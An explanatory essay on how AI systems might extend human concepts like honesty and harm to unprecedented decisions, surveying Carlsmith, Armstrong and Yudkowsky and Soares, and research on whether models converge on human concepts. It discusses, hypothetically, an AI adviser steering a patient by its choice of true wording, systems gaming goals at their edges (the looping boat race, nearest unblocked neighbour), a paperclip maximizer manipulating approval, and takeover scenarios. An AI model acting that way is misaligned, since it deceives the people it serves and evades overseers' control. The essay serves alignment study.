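# Human concepts in AI decision-making, and how they apply to decisions no human has faced

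## What it means to extend a concept to a new case

Companies that build AI systems often describe the behaviour they want in everyday moral words, such as "helpful", "harmless" and "honest", and hope that the systems will make decisions by those concepts. People formed these concepts while dealing with one another in ordinary human situations. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), points out that AI systems will probably face very different decisions, because they will know and be able to do far more than people. He asks how such systems can come to apply human concepts to those decisions in ways that people would endorse. This is hardest when a system cannot easily ask a human first, for instance because no human could understand the decision, there is no time, or the way of asking would shape the answer.

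Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy and works on the values of the Claude models at Anthropic, the company that develops them. He posted the essay on 29 January 2026 and speaks in it for himself, not his employer. He thinks that philosophers have long practised the skill that AI systems will need. A philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept and then tests it on unusual cases. The textbook example is knowledge, which for a long time seemed to be well described as "justified true belief". Someone might glance at a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and correctly conclude that it is noon. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people hesitate to say that she knows the time. The analysis fails in this odd case, although it works in ordinary ones. An AI system that uses concepts to make decisions would often have to deal with odd cases while it acts.

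### Helpful, honest, harmless

The three words come from Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they proposed calling an AI system "aligned", meaning that it acts in line with human preferences and values, if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because the three are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system, but they acknowledged that the criteria are subtle and ambiguous. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same criteria as a pragmatic definition of an aligned assistant. A helpful system tries to serve the interests of the people it works for, which normally means making a real attempt at the task they set. An honest system tries to give accurate information, shows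 how sure it is, and does not try to deceive anyone. A harmless system tries not to hurt people and does not help others to hurt them.

These definitions leave much open. Askell and colleagues noted that honesty combines several conditions, including making only true claims and not causing false beliefs in the listener, and that these will sometimes conflict. They also noted that helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion if being harmed is never in a person's interest and withholding something in her interest always harms her. They kept the two separate because they found it easier to work with a distinction between actively harming someone and withholding a benefit.

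Researchers have not settled on common meanings for "honest" and "helpful". Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Prioritization First, Principles Second* that in some studies a model counts as honest if it admits what it does not know, while in others it must also stay objective and not pander to the user. What counts as helpful differs between a tutoring system and a general assistant. So both words are already used somewhat loosely in familiar cases.

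### From a situation to an action

The path from a situation to an action has four stages. The first is the situation itself, meaning everything that is in fact the case. Next, the system describes the situation by its features, such as "the user is a child" or "this file has no backup". It then applies the concept to that description and reaches a verdict, for example that deleting the file would be harmful. Finally, it acts on the verdict. A real system need not go through these stages one by one, and a language model may produce an answer without forming an explicit verdict. Separating the stages is useful mainly for locating mistakes.

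*Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its models to behave, contains a case that illustrates the steps. A user asks which common household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. The user's purpose is part of the situation, but the model cannot see it. The model can see, or reasonably guess, that the answer is easy to find elsewhere, that it is useful for safety, and that most of the people who would send this message are curious or careful. On that description, answering is not harmful, and the model should say which products to keep apart. If the user asks for detailed instructions for making the gas at home, that changes the description and therefore the verdict, and Anthropic wants the model to hesitate.

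The second step can fail because the description is wrong or leaves out something that matters. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a post that promotes militaristic aggression, and the model refuses. The user then asks for a post that encourages people to build a strong national defence. This request would look harmless on its own, but it follows the refusal and has the same purpose, so it is a way of getting the refused text by describing it differently. A system whose description omits the first message may reach the wrong verdict even if its concept of harm is good. It needs more information, or better attention to the information it has.

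The other failure occurs at the third step. Here the description is correct, nothing relevant is missing, and the concept still gives no clear verdict. More facts about the situation will not help, since the doubt concerns the concept. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture" covers the general possibility, and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers the version in which the features behind a concept stop fitting a changed world or a better model of it. From outside, the two failures can look the same. An observer sees only a surprising action and cannot tell from the action alone whether the system misread the situation or extended the concept in a way that people would reject. (A system may also reach a clear verdict and act against it, but that is a fault in its motivation and leaves the concept untouched.)

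### A hot dog and a pig

Carlsmith's trivial example of an unclear verdict is whether a hot dog is a sandwich. People who argue about this all know that the bun is usually one piece of bread, cut open along one side, but they have no agreed rule for what counts as a sandwich. The rules "a filling held in bread" and "a filling between two separate pieces of bread" both include a cheese sandwich and exclude a bowl of soup, but only the first includes the usual hot dog. The extension of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies, so these two rules give the word "sandwich" different extensions. Someone who decides that a hot dog is or isn't a sandwich has extended the concept to a new kind of case.

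Many different concepts can fit the same past usage. Three yes-or-no features allow 2³ = 8 different descriptions. If usage has settled whether the concept applies to six of them, two are open, and 2² = 4 different concepts agree with everything people have said so far. Ten features allow 1,024 descriptions. Even if usage had settled 1,000 of those, the remaining 24 could be settled in 2²⁴ ways, which is more than 16 million. Most of the resulting concepts would be absurd, but past cases alone don't rule them out. People also rely on similarity, simplicity and what the concept is for.

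Machine learning has terms for the same difficulty. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use, and a case far from the training cases is out of distribution. Generalization is how a system applies what it learned from the training cases to others. Carlsmith compares people's intuitions and existing practices to training data, because they give some grounding for a limited range of cases and less as the cases become stranger. The comparison holds up well, except that a person can leave a strange case undecided, while a trained system that has to respond will generalize in some way even where human usage doesn't settle the case. Its output may not show that the case was unusual.

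A system also does not always carry over what its developers had in mind. To illustrate this risk, Anthropic describes training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not help the person. The model might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it, and that trait could then appear in unrelated conversations. The example shows why good behaviour on the training cases is weak evidence about behaviour in other cases, because the narrow rule and the broad trait would produce the same answers in training.

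The stakes are much higher when the question is whether pigs may be used for medical experiments. Carlsmith observes that even a single set of values can lead to different answers, depending on how one refines its concepts. One example is the principle that no one may harm an individual for the benefit of others without that individual's consent. People confidently apply it to adult patients in a clinical trial, but pigs cannot consent. If the principle protects whoever can suffer, it forbids painful experiments on pigs. If it protects only those who can give or refuse consent, it does not cover pigs, but it does not cover infants either, which hardly anyone will accept. A defender of the second reading must then revise the principle or give up a judgment about infants. Adjusting principles and judgments about cases in this way can lead to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where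 the two fit each other, but different people can reach different equilibria.

Carlsmith doubts that questions of this kind always have one objectively correct answer. People may still care a great deal that others extend their concepts the way they would themselves. They may be unable to describe that way, and it may be complicated and depend on accidents of human psychology. He therefore uses the term "human-like philosophy", rather than "correct philosophy", for the way of refining and extending concepts that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is also objectively right. If he is right, an AI system could excel at mathematics and science, where any intelligent reasoner might arrive at similar methods, and still extend the concept of harm in a way people would reject.

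Humans do not endorse one way of doing philosophy, which is an obvious worry for this idea. Carlsmith accepts this and treats "whose philosophy?" as the same sort of question as "aligned to whom?", on which he takes no strong position. A reader commenting on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is more troubled. The reader argues that people disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers then seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or have AI systems reproduce the whole range of traditions, and the reader finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith's analogy clarifies what kind of problem this is but doesn't make it smaller. The problem matters less in the many cases where almost everyone would reject a given extension, but it matters a great deal in the case of pigs.

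The two examples also differ in how much a mistake matters. Carlsmith suggests that the stakes often fall as a case becomes less clear. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a grid that copies itself by simple rules, is alive, but the features that make the question hard are also reasons to care less about the answer. The stakes are low for the hot dog too, but not for the pig, where an error in one direction means serious suffering for animals and an error in the other could mean that patients go without a treatment. A system that took an unclear verdict as a sign of low stakes would therefore go wrong in the cases where people have most reason to want care.

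### A medical adviser that can predict the patient

Advising a patient raises these difficulties together. Suppose a man has a tumour and must choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gives him the better chance of being alive in five years, but one patient in ten dies within a month of the operation, while hardly anyone dies during radiation. An AI adviser has to explain the options, and it can do so truthfully in many ways.

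The wording is likely to matter. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* repeats an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people find a 90% chance of surviving the first month more reassuring than the equivalent 10% chance of dying in it. In the experiment reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw only the mortality figures were less inclined to choose surgery than those who saw the survival figures or both sets. Similarly, in a randomized study included in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, negative wording made a more toxic but more effective treatment less attractive than positive or mixed wording did. Giving all the figures may be the fairest policy, but these results do not show that it is neutral.

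The patients did not necessarily reason badly. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the assumption that a rational person must respond the same way to two logically equivalent statements, and a patient might sensibly take a doctor's choice of words as a hint about what the doctor thinks. The example depends only on the fact that choices vary with wording.

These studies report average differences between groups, and the choices in them were often hypothetical. The adviser in the example has an idealized, much stronger ability. It knows which treatment this particular patient will choose after hearing each true wording of the options. Some patients will choose the same treatment whatever the wording, but others will choose surgery after some wordings and radiation after the rest. When the adviser selects a wording for a patient of the second kind, it knowingly selects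 his treatment as well. It could ask him how he would like to hear the options, but it would have to word that question too, and it might be able to predict his answer to each version.

A human doctor, by contrast, may know that survival figures tend to push people towards surgery, but she does not know what this man will do, so she can pick a reasonable wording and leave the decision with him. People worked out what counts as honest advice among speakers who, like her, could not predict what a particular listener would decide.

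The adviser handles the second step well. It describes the situation accurately, and its description includes which choice will follow from each true sentence, which no human adviser's description has ever included. The problem comes at the third step. If honesty requires only making true claims and creating no false beliefs, every wording in *W* that leaves the patient with a correct picture of the odds is honest, including one the adviser picked because it leads to surgery. Many people would hesitate to call that honest, though they might reconsider if they learned that surgery was the better treatment for him.

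## Whether AI systems need human concepts to make decisions

The medical adviser had to settle whether choosing a wording for its effect counts as honest only because people want it to be honest in their sense of the word. So it makes sense to ask why an AI system should use human concepts before asking how it should extend them. The answer depends on what the concept is for.

### Three jobs for a concept

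A concept can help to model the world, that is, to describe it in a way that allows good predictions. The adviser has to predict how the tumour will develop under each treatment. The most reliable sign might be a pattern in the scans that doctors have no word for, and the adviser should still use it. People don't share all their working concepts with each other either. In the first part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a pair of posts, Armstrong imagines a wandering doctor who sorts rocks by whether they are pretty or boring, or by whether they are in the way. A geologist would describe the same rocks with a much richer set of features, but would have a poorer set than the doctor for illnesses. Each has the features that suit their purposes, and the facts about rocks and illnesses show whether those features work.

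A concept can also help to express what someone wants, as "harm" does in the instruction to avoid harming the patient, and to explain a decision afterwards.

Explanations need human concepts because the patient has to understand them, but those concepts can be added at the end. A weather model computes pressure, wind and moisture at many points, and a forecaster turns the result into "a storm tonight". Armstrong notes that a list of the expected positions of future atoms could be accurate and still mean nothing to us. People need summaries in their own terms, and somebody has to judge which details to include. A bad summary can hide the real reason for a decision. If the adviser recommends surgery because of the pattern in the scans but tells the man it is because he is young and fit, he will understand the explanation but won't be able to use it to check the decision.

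So an AI system does not need human-like concepts for modelling, and to explain its decisions it only needs to translate its concepts well and truthfully into terms people understand. Most of the disagreement is about the concepts used to state goals.

The jobs overlap in one respect, because people are part of the world that the system models. To predict people well, a system needs some grasp of what they mean by "harm" and "honest", since these concepts affect what they do. It could have that grasp and still be guided by something else. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, recalls an old phrase about a genie that knows what you meant but doesn't care. He is still somewhat encouraged by how developers build current systems. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it has to pick up concepts like honesty very early. He thinks this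 makes those concepts more likely to end up structuring its motives. Researchers can partly check this by measuring which concepts trained models use.

### Heat, vitalism and suffering

The simplest reason to want human concepts in a system's goals is that people give few instructions, and give them in human words. In Armstrong's example from *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo can understand that he must throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom without being told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. A listener who shares the speaker's concepts fills in thousands of such conditions unasked, but nobody could write them all down for a listener who doesn't.

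A system whose goals are stated in human concepts still needs those concepts after it learns that its picture of the world was wrong. Armstrong (2026), in the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, compares concepts used to predict with concepts used to value. Scientists refined the concept of heat, which many had once thought was a kind of fluid, and discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force that dead matter lacks. Both changes were improvements because the new concepts predicted more and let people do more. A system told to avoid human suffering may also come to see the world in new terms, perhaps as particles or fields, and may find that it predicts everything just as well without any concept of suffering. It can't drop the concept, because it must still follow the instruction, so it has to work out what suffering amounts to in the new picture.

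Armstrong states this more exactly. Let *U* be the real goal, a function that scores possible worlds by how good they are. The system normally has no access to *U*. It has a list of features *F* and a score *U_F* that it calculates from them. The features are useful for the goal if plans that score well on *U_F* also score well on *U*, and plans that score badly on one score badly on the other. (Features that are enough to state a goal may not be enough to reach it. In Pac-Man, a player can see from the points counter what to aim for, but not where the ghosts are.) When the old model breaks down, the system moves to new features *F′*. If only prediction and control matter, it can pick whichever *F′* improves both. To preserve a value, it must also find a new score *U_F′* that carries on the old one, and observation alone does not help it choose that score.

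Suppose an AI system has been using smiles as its measure of happiness, and then learns that smiling usually goes together with feeling happy, the release of certain hormones, changes in the brain and saying that one is happy. These measures agreed in all its past cases, so any of them could replace smiles in its score. If a drug then fixed people's faces in a smile, the system could observe that smiles no longer matched the other measures, but not which measure people had wanted all along. People would know at once that it wasn't the smile, because they have a concept of happiness.

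The contrast is slightly overstated. People do give up concepts that once expressed what they valued, such as the kind of honour a gentleman had to defend in a duel. Carlsmith also doubts that there is always a true answer about whether a concept still applies once science has changed how we understand the world. He suspects that this depends partly on whether people are disposed to keep using the concept or drop it, and he doesn't limit the point to ethics. Armstrong's argument still restricts the reasons for abandoning a value. People may one day revise or abandon one, but a system should not abandon it for them merely because its predictions work as well without it.

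Another argument concerns systems meant to learn people's values by watching them. Sunayana Rane and colleagues hold that value alignment presupposes "concept alignment", their term for people and machines sharing concepts. If the man with the tumour chooses radiation, a system that describes the treatments only by the chance of being alive in five years must infer that he made a mistake or doesn't much mind dying, because radiation is the worse option by that measure. If the description also includes the chance of dying within the month, the same choice might show that he wants to be sure of seeing his daughter's wedding in three weeks. Watching more patients without adding to the description won't correct the error, and will make the system more confident that patients are careless about their lives.

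This is a strong argument for being able to represent human concepts but a weaker one for using them to make decisions, because a system might understand why the man chose radiation and still base its own conduct on something else.

### Deciding by approval, or by a concept that is nearly ours

A system could rely on people's reactions instead of a concept such as harm. It could ask whether its overseers would approve of an action, or developers could judge the action by outcomes they can measure, such as survival rates and complaints. This works as long as the measure tracks what people care about and the approval is informed and uncoerced. But Armstrong finds "informed" and "uncoerced" as hard to define as anything they would replace. Pointing a gun at someone is plainly coercion. Telling a parent "do this or your child dies; no time to explain" also puts them under enormous pressure, but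 we would want the system to say it if it were true and the system had not caused the situation or let it develop. Defining which approval counts therefore still requires human concepts.

Carlsmith's alternative is more promising, because it only requires concepts that overlap with ours. He calls a motive human-like if human concepts structure it, whether or not any human has such a motive. A machine that wanted only paperclips would qualify, provided that it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. He then imagines two AI systems that differ in one respect. The first cares about honesty and refuses to lie even where lying would bring it power. Its developers have already dealt with the obvious ways this could go wrong, so it doesn't look for a technically honest way to take over, obsess over the tiny chance that one of its remarks might count as a lie, or build a second system to lie on its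 behalf. The other system cares instead about "schmonesty", a concept that leads it to behave honestly throughout training and testing, without pretending, but that differs from honesty in certain other cases.

Carlsmith says that the schmonest system need not be dangerous, because schmonesty may overlap with honesty in the new cases that matter, just as it did in training. Similarly, suppose Bob and Sally both care a great deal about honesty and agree about nearly every everyday case, but would disagree about some far-fetched ones. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, learning that Bob's concept differs slightly from hers gives you some reason to doubt Bob, but it would be odd to conclude that he will deceive you. In his later essay, Carlsmith adds that the system's way of extending its concept might also be somewhat inhuman, which he calls "schmilosophy", and that schmonesty and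 schmilosophy together could still produce honest conduct in the cases that matter.

The example assumes that the honest system is safe, so it can only show that an imperfect match is compatible with safety. As evidence that an imperfect match is often good enough, Carlsmith cites image classifiers, programs that sort pictures by what they contain. People can construct pictures that fool a classifier but would fool no human, so it evidently doesn't recognize cats the way we do. It still handles new photographs of cats well enough for practical use, including many unlike those it learned from. Carlsmith compares identifying the pictures that contain cats and choosing one of them to identifying the actions that fit a sensible reading of instructions and choosing one of those. If training on accurate examples carries over to new cases in the first task, he sees no reason in principle why it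 should fail to in the second, so long as the system isn't deliberately misleading its testers.

The comparison deserves some weight, but Carlsmith himself says that systems able to destroy the world would have to be far more reliable than image classifiers. A system that chooses actions also generates many of the candidates itself and may have a reason to get a particular one accepted, whereas a classifier labels photographs that people give it and gains nothing by mistaking a dog for a cat.

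### The argument that a near match is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known argument for pessimism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith sets it out in four steps. First, present methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training. Second, the world that would best satisfy those drives is one that humans would consider practically worthless. Third, a superintelligent system could create that world, because it could take over and then pursue its goals with full force. Fourth, if people build superintelligence by anything like present methods, it will therefore take over and leave a worthless world behind.

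One of the authors' main analogies is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, and it produced creatures who like sex and rich food. The mismatch became plain once they could make condoms and ice cream. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have aimed human motives directly at reproductive fitness, because until recently no human had the concept, whereas a language model learns the concept of honesty early in its training. He also thinks that people who treat each strange episode with an AI system as evidence that alignment is hard should count the much more common uneventful ones as evidence that it is easier. Still, he finds it plausible that present systems' motives are quite alien, and he calls some of the reasoning that researchers have recorded from them "fairly creepy".

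Carlsmith sees an older argument behind this one, in which the motives need not be alien, just not exactly right. Its central idea is that human value is fragile. Two ways of scoring possible worlds that differ only slightly may agree about ordinary worlds and still disagree completely about which world is best, and a powerful optimizer looks for the best. Yudkowsky himself now puts less weight on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to come that close, and he expects a system's goals to be roughly right on the training cases and very different where they reach their maximum. So he would probably not accept that the concept in question is as close to honesty as schmonesty is.

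Carlsmith accepts the fragility of value for a system that people trust to shape the whole future without correction, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI. But he thinks nobody should be trying to build one, and that the aim should be systems that follow instructions and let people correct them, which is roughly what researchers mean by "corrigible". He thinks the argument has a gap for these systems. Alien motives mean that a system will behave strangely on some inputs, but those may not include the dangerous inputs it actually receives, and the strange behaviour may make the system useless rather than lead it to try to seize power.

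That reply is more convincing if systems don't have to be safe under all conditions, and Carlsmith thinks they don't. A concept, he argues, only has to withstand the optimization that a system will actually apply to it, at the system's level of ability. In his cat example, recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs takes a fairly good concept of "cat", but producing the most cat-like image possible probably takes a much better one. Constraints on behaviour resemble the recognition task. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An adviser that maximized honesty might read every relevant study aloud to the man with the tumour, whereas one that only refuses to deceive him can also consider what he needs to know.

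He also gives reasons that concern the stakes. The features that make a case unclear often make it less important, as with the cellular automaton, though the pig was an exception. People also constantly get philosophical questions wrong, such as whether a remark was dishonest, and still get by. AI systems will make such mistakes too. Some will be serious, but most can be corrected. And the acts that people fear most are easy to recognize. No one needs a subtle theory of harm to see that a system should not kill everyone, copy itself to computers outside its developers' control or lie about its motives.

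### What happens when a system searches

Yudkowsky's older example of the paperclip maximizer challenges this view. He says people could not even build a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, because maximizing the number would push it towards boundary cases that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Suppose it had to ask us about each doubtful object and go ahead only if we said yes. The boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes" would cause the same problem. For example, the machine might count someone as having said yes when it had worded the question so that no other answer was likely.

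Armstrong argues more generally that an optimizing system will search the "weird edges" of its goals because it may score highly there, and that these edges are also where the score is most likely to differ from what people really wanted. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Armstrong mentions a warning sign that a system might use on itself. If a new version of a goal suddenly turns out to be very easy to achieve, it is probably only a stand-in for the goal. In a boat-racing game, for example, a player might find that spinning in circles forever earns the most points. The player can discover this just by exploring the game, but needs some idea of what the points were for to see that nobody wanted it.

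Using honesty as a constraint protects it only partly. A system that isn't maximizing honesty may still be maximizing something that honesty obstructs, such as profit, which gives it a reason to look for a profitable plan that only just passes as honest. If it is forbidden to lie, it may find something equally bad that its own concept of lying doesn't cover. This is known as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and Carlsmith counts it among the biggest obstacles to building corrigible systems.

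A concept that reliably rejects a single dishonest plan can become nearly useless when a system searches through thousands of them. Suppose schmonesty lets through one in every thousand dishonest plans. A system that considers only one such plan will almost certainly reject it. If it goes through 100 looking for one that passes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. For 1,000 plans the chance is about 63%, and for 10,000 it is over 99.99%. The rate of one in a thousand is invented, and the calculation treats the plans as independent, which real plans are not.

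Armstrong and Carlsmith therefore agree that hard searching exposes small flaws, and Carlsmith's tolerance for those flaws depends on keeping such searching to a minimum. He proposes several ways to limit it. Developers can restrict what a system is able to do, so that there are fewer dangerous plans to find. They can give many systems only short-term tasks, for which gaining power would not help in time. When a system does pursue a long-term goal, it can do so on someone's instructions, which can also set limits on the goal.

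Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligent AI will constantly be in "situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith calls this plausible but avoidable. Developers could raise a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it more freedom without changing its abilities again. People would then have studied the system's mind before it faced new situations. The plan fails if competing companies aren't patient enough to follow it.

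Strengthening the constraint against lying can create a different problem. If the constraint carries too little weight, the system will lie whenever enough is at stake. If lying is absolutely forbidden, the system may focus on reducing the probability that anything it does counts as a lie, and become little use for anything else. Carlsmith concludes that the weight has to be finite and well balanced. A commenter on the essay doubts that this will hold in a very capable system, because the planning that achieves a hard task will always conflict with the constraints on it. The commenter would prefer to make keeping people in control the system's goal. That might remove the conflict, but, as in the paperclip example, the system would then be maximizing a human concept, in this case "control".

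No one has yet worked out an argument on the most important point, which is whether slightly different criteria for accepting correction would lead to a catastrophic grab for power even if they produced identical behaviour in training. Carlsmith observes that people have argued, though not very fully, that slightly wrong values lead a strong optimizer to a worthless world, but he has not seen a similar argument about criteria for accepting correction. He also notes that the usual reasons for thinking that value is fragile would apply to slight differences between humans, so anyone who accepts them should worry about people too. One possible answer is that AI systems differ from us far more than we differ from each other. He guesses that constraints are less fragile than long-term goals, or at least fail less dangerously, though he says he is open to arguments that he is wrong.

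### Where the match has to be closer

Carlsmith says that relying on AI systems with somewhat alien concepts would be extremely frightening, though such concepts may be tolerable, and that people should try very hard not to bet on this working. Part of the problem is that alien concepts are harder to predict. Even if an AI's alien concept, "schmonesty", in fact agrees with honesty in every case that will ever arise, the developers can't know this in advance. They would have more reason for confidence in a system that had our concept.

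He also asks for a much closer match in cases where people would need careful reflection just to tell whether a system had extended a concept correctly, and where a mistake could do permanent damage. His examples include early decisions about settling space and about how to govern the world after very capable AI arrives, if those decisions were hard to reverse. In such cases, the subtler parts of a concept begin to matter, and so does how the system extends it. It may be impossible to separate the two. When two philosophers disagree about an odd case, it is often unclear whether they started from different concepts or reasoned differently from the same one.

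Many such decisions can wait. Carlsmith suggests first building systems that reliably avoid the obvious dangers, then using them to work out how to make later systems more human-like or how to bring more human thinking into the decisions themselves. Manipulation has to be dealt with earlier, because the systems that help with this research will already be talking to the researchers and may already be able to steer them. The same is true of the medical adviser, because neither the patient nor his doctor is likely to notice if its concept of honesty is slightly off.

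## What concepts trained models have been found to use

A system like the medical adviser may end up with our concept of honesty or one that is slightly off, depending on what training tends to produce. Some researchers think that any good learner will arrive at much the same concepts, because some ways of dividing up the world are more useful than others. Others expect stronger systems to find concepts that people lack and to have little use for some of ours.

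### Why different learners might agree

The natural abstraction hypothesis is AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's version of the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict what the gas will do from just a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. Almost nothing else about the molecules makes a difference at that distance. Wentworth expects much of the world to be like this, so that very different minds would find the same summaries useful.

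Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space where inputs the network treats as similar lie close together. They think these arrangements of points become more alike as networks grow and learn more tasks, even if one network has seen only images and another only text. They give three reasons. Fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for a few. If there is a best arrangement, a larger network is more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

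"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also works out an idealized case in which the world is a sequence of separate events. For two events *a* and *b*, *K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] measures how much more often they occur close together than they would by chance. Under mild conditions, a network trained to tell pairs that occurred together from random pairs does best when the similarity between its representations of two events equals *K*, apart from a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description of its own, pictures occur together just as often as the matching descriptions do, so *K* is the same for both. A network trained on the pictures would then learn the same similarities as one trained on the descriptions.

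Real pictures and descriptions each leave out different things. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The same goes for honesty, since a photograph of two people talking doesn't show whether one is deceiving the other.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the shared concepts may not be human ones. Systems that predict the world better than people do might converge on concepts that no human has reached. Their agreement with people would then rise as they approached human ability and fall once they passed it. If human concepts are already the natural ones, agreement should keep rising or level off. Tests that use familiar things such as chairs and robins can't easily distinguish these predictions, because people already know as much about such things as anyone needs to. Huh and colleagues add that developers often want systems to imitate human reasoning,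 which could make networks human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### How alike the networks are

Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by listing each item's nearest neighbours according to each network and measuring what share of the neighbours appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled each other more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models about a set of Wikipedia pictures and their captions. But that agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where identical lists score 1. With ten neighbours per list, this means the lists share fewer than two on average. Random lists drawn from a thousand items would score about 0.01, so the networks have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

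Later papers have made the result look weaker. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better models resemble each other more only on the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the models would be converging to. Gröger and colleagues challenge the result on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue that part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the number of possible correlations grows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar arrangements but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation.

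### Models and people on everyday things

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) compared models with people using a psychology task that involves picking the odd one out of three objects. They collected 4.7 million choices, covering 1,854 objects, from language models, some of which could also process images. They could account for these choices with 66 interpretable dimensions, which grouped the objects much as people do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the representations models form while inferring a concept from context predict people's judgments and resemble patterns of brain activity.

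Language models match human concepts more closely in some areas than in others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated 4,442 words. Both models matched people well on dimensions such as emotion but less well on those involving the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. The closer match on non-sensory dimensions is mildly encouraging for words like "honest", which have little to do with sight or touch. But a model can rate a word as people do and still apply it differently to a particular act.

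In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined the internal numbers of more than 40 models, using data that psychologists had collected in the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, and record how good an example of its category people judged each item to be. The test requires access to these numbers, so the researchers could not include closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters.

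A standard algorithm first sorted each model's points into as many groups as there were human categories. The match between the two groupings was scored from 0, for chance agreement, to 1, for identical groupings. All the models did better than chance, averaging about 0.55 in their best layers. Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

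Agreement within categories was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's point for "robin" was closer to "bird" than its point for "penguin" was. The correlation with people's ratings was below 0.15 for most models of the type now used for chatbots, and 0.38 for BERT. It was weaker still in the layers that separated the categories best. The method is rough, because a model may represent typicality in some form other than the distance between two words, and might give the human answer if asked. But typicality matters for extending a concept, because two people who both call robins and penguins birds could easily disagree about a newly discovered animal if they differ on which features make a bird typical.

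Shani and colleagues explain the difference by a trade-off between compression and nuance. They give every way of grouping items a cost, where lower is better:

*L* = (bits of information that the group gives about the item) + *β* × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group).

When 16 items are sorted into four equal groups, knowing an item's group narrows the possibilities from 16 to four, which gives two bits of information. One large group would give zero bits, but its members would be far apart. With *β* set to 1, groupings taken from the models always had a lower *L* than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep details that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the sorting algorithm reduces the same squared distances that *L* includes.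 *L* also had no clear relation to how well a model did on a general knowledge test.

A study of OLMo-7B at 57 stages of its training found that the model reached 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of training. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that language models learn human concepts early, at least for categories such as birds and furniture.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

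The best evidence that trained models use concepts beyond ours comes from AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself rather than learning from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from its network that seemed to go beyond existing human chess knowledge. They then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving them.

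A system can find useful concepts that the best human experts lack, and people can learn at least some of them. However, the AlphaZero study included only four players, and it could hardly have identified a concept that no human can grasp. AlphaZero is also a specialist, whereas Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that are good at many tasks.

A chess grandmaster who finds a move strange can play on and see whether it wins. But in ethics, as with Armstrong's smiles and happiness, observation alone would not show whether a surprising extension of "honest" was right.

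### Concepts that have words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates how far Claude models reason with concepts they could put into words. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for each token. The researchers wanted to know which words a given *h* tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

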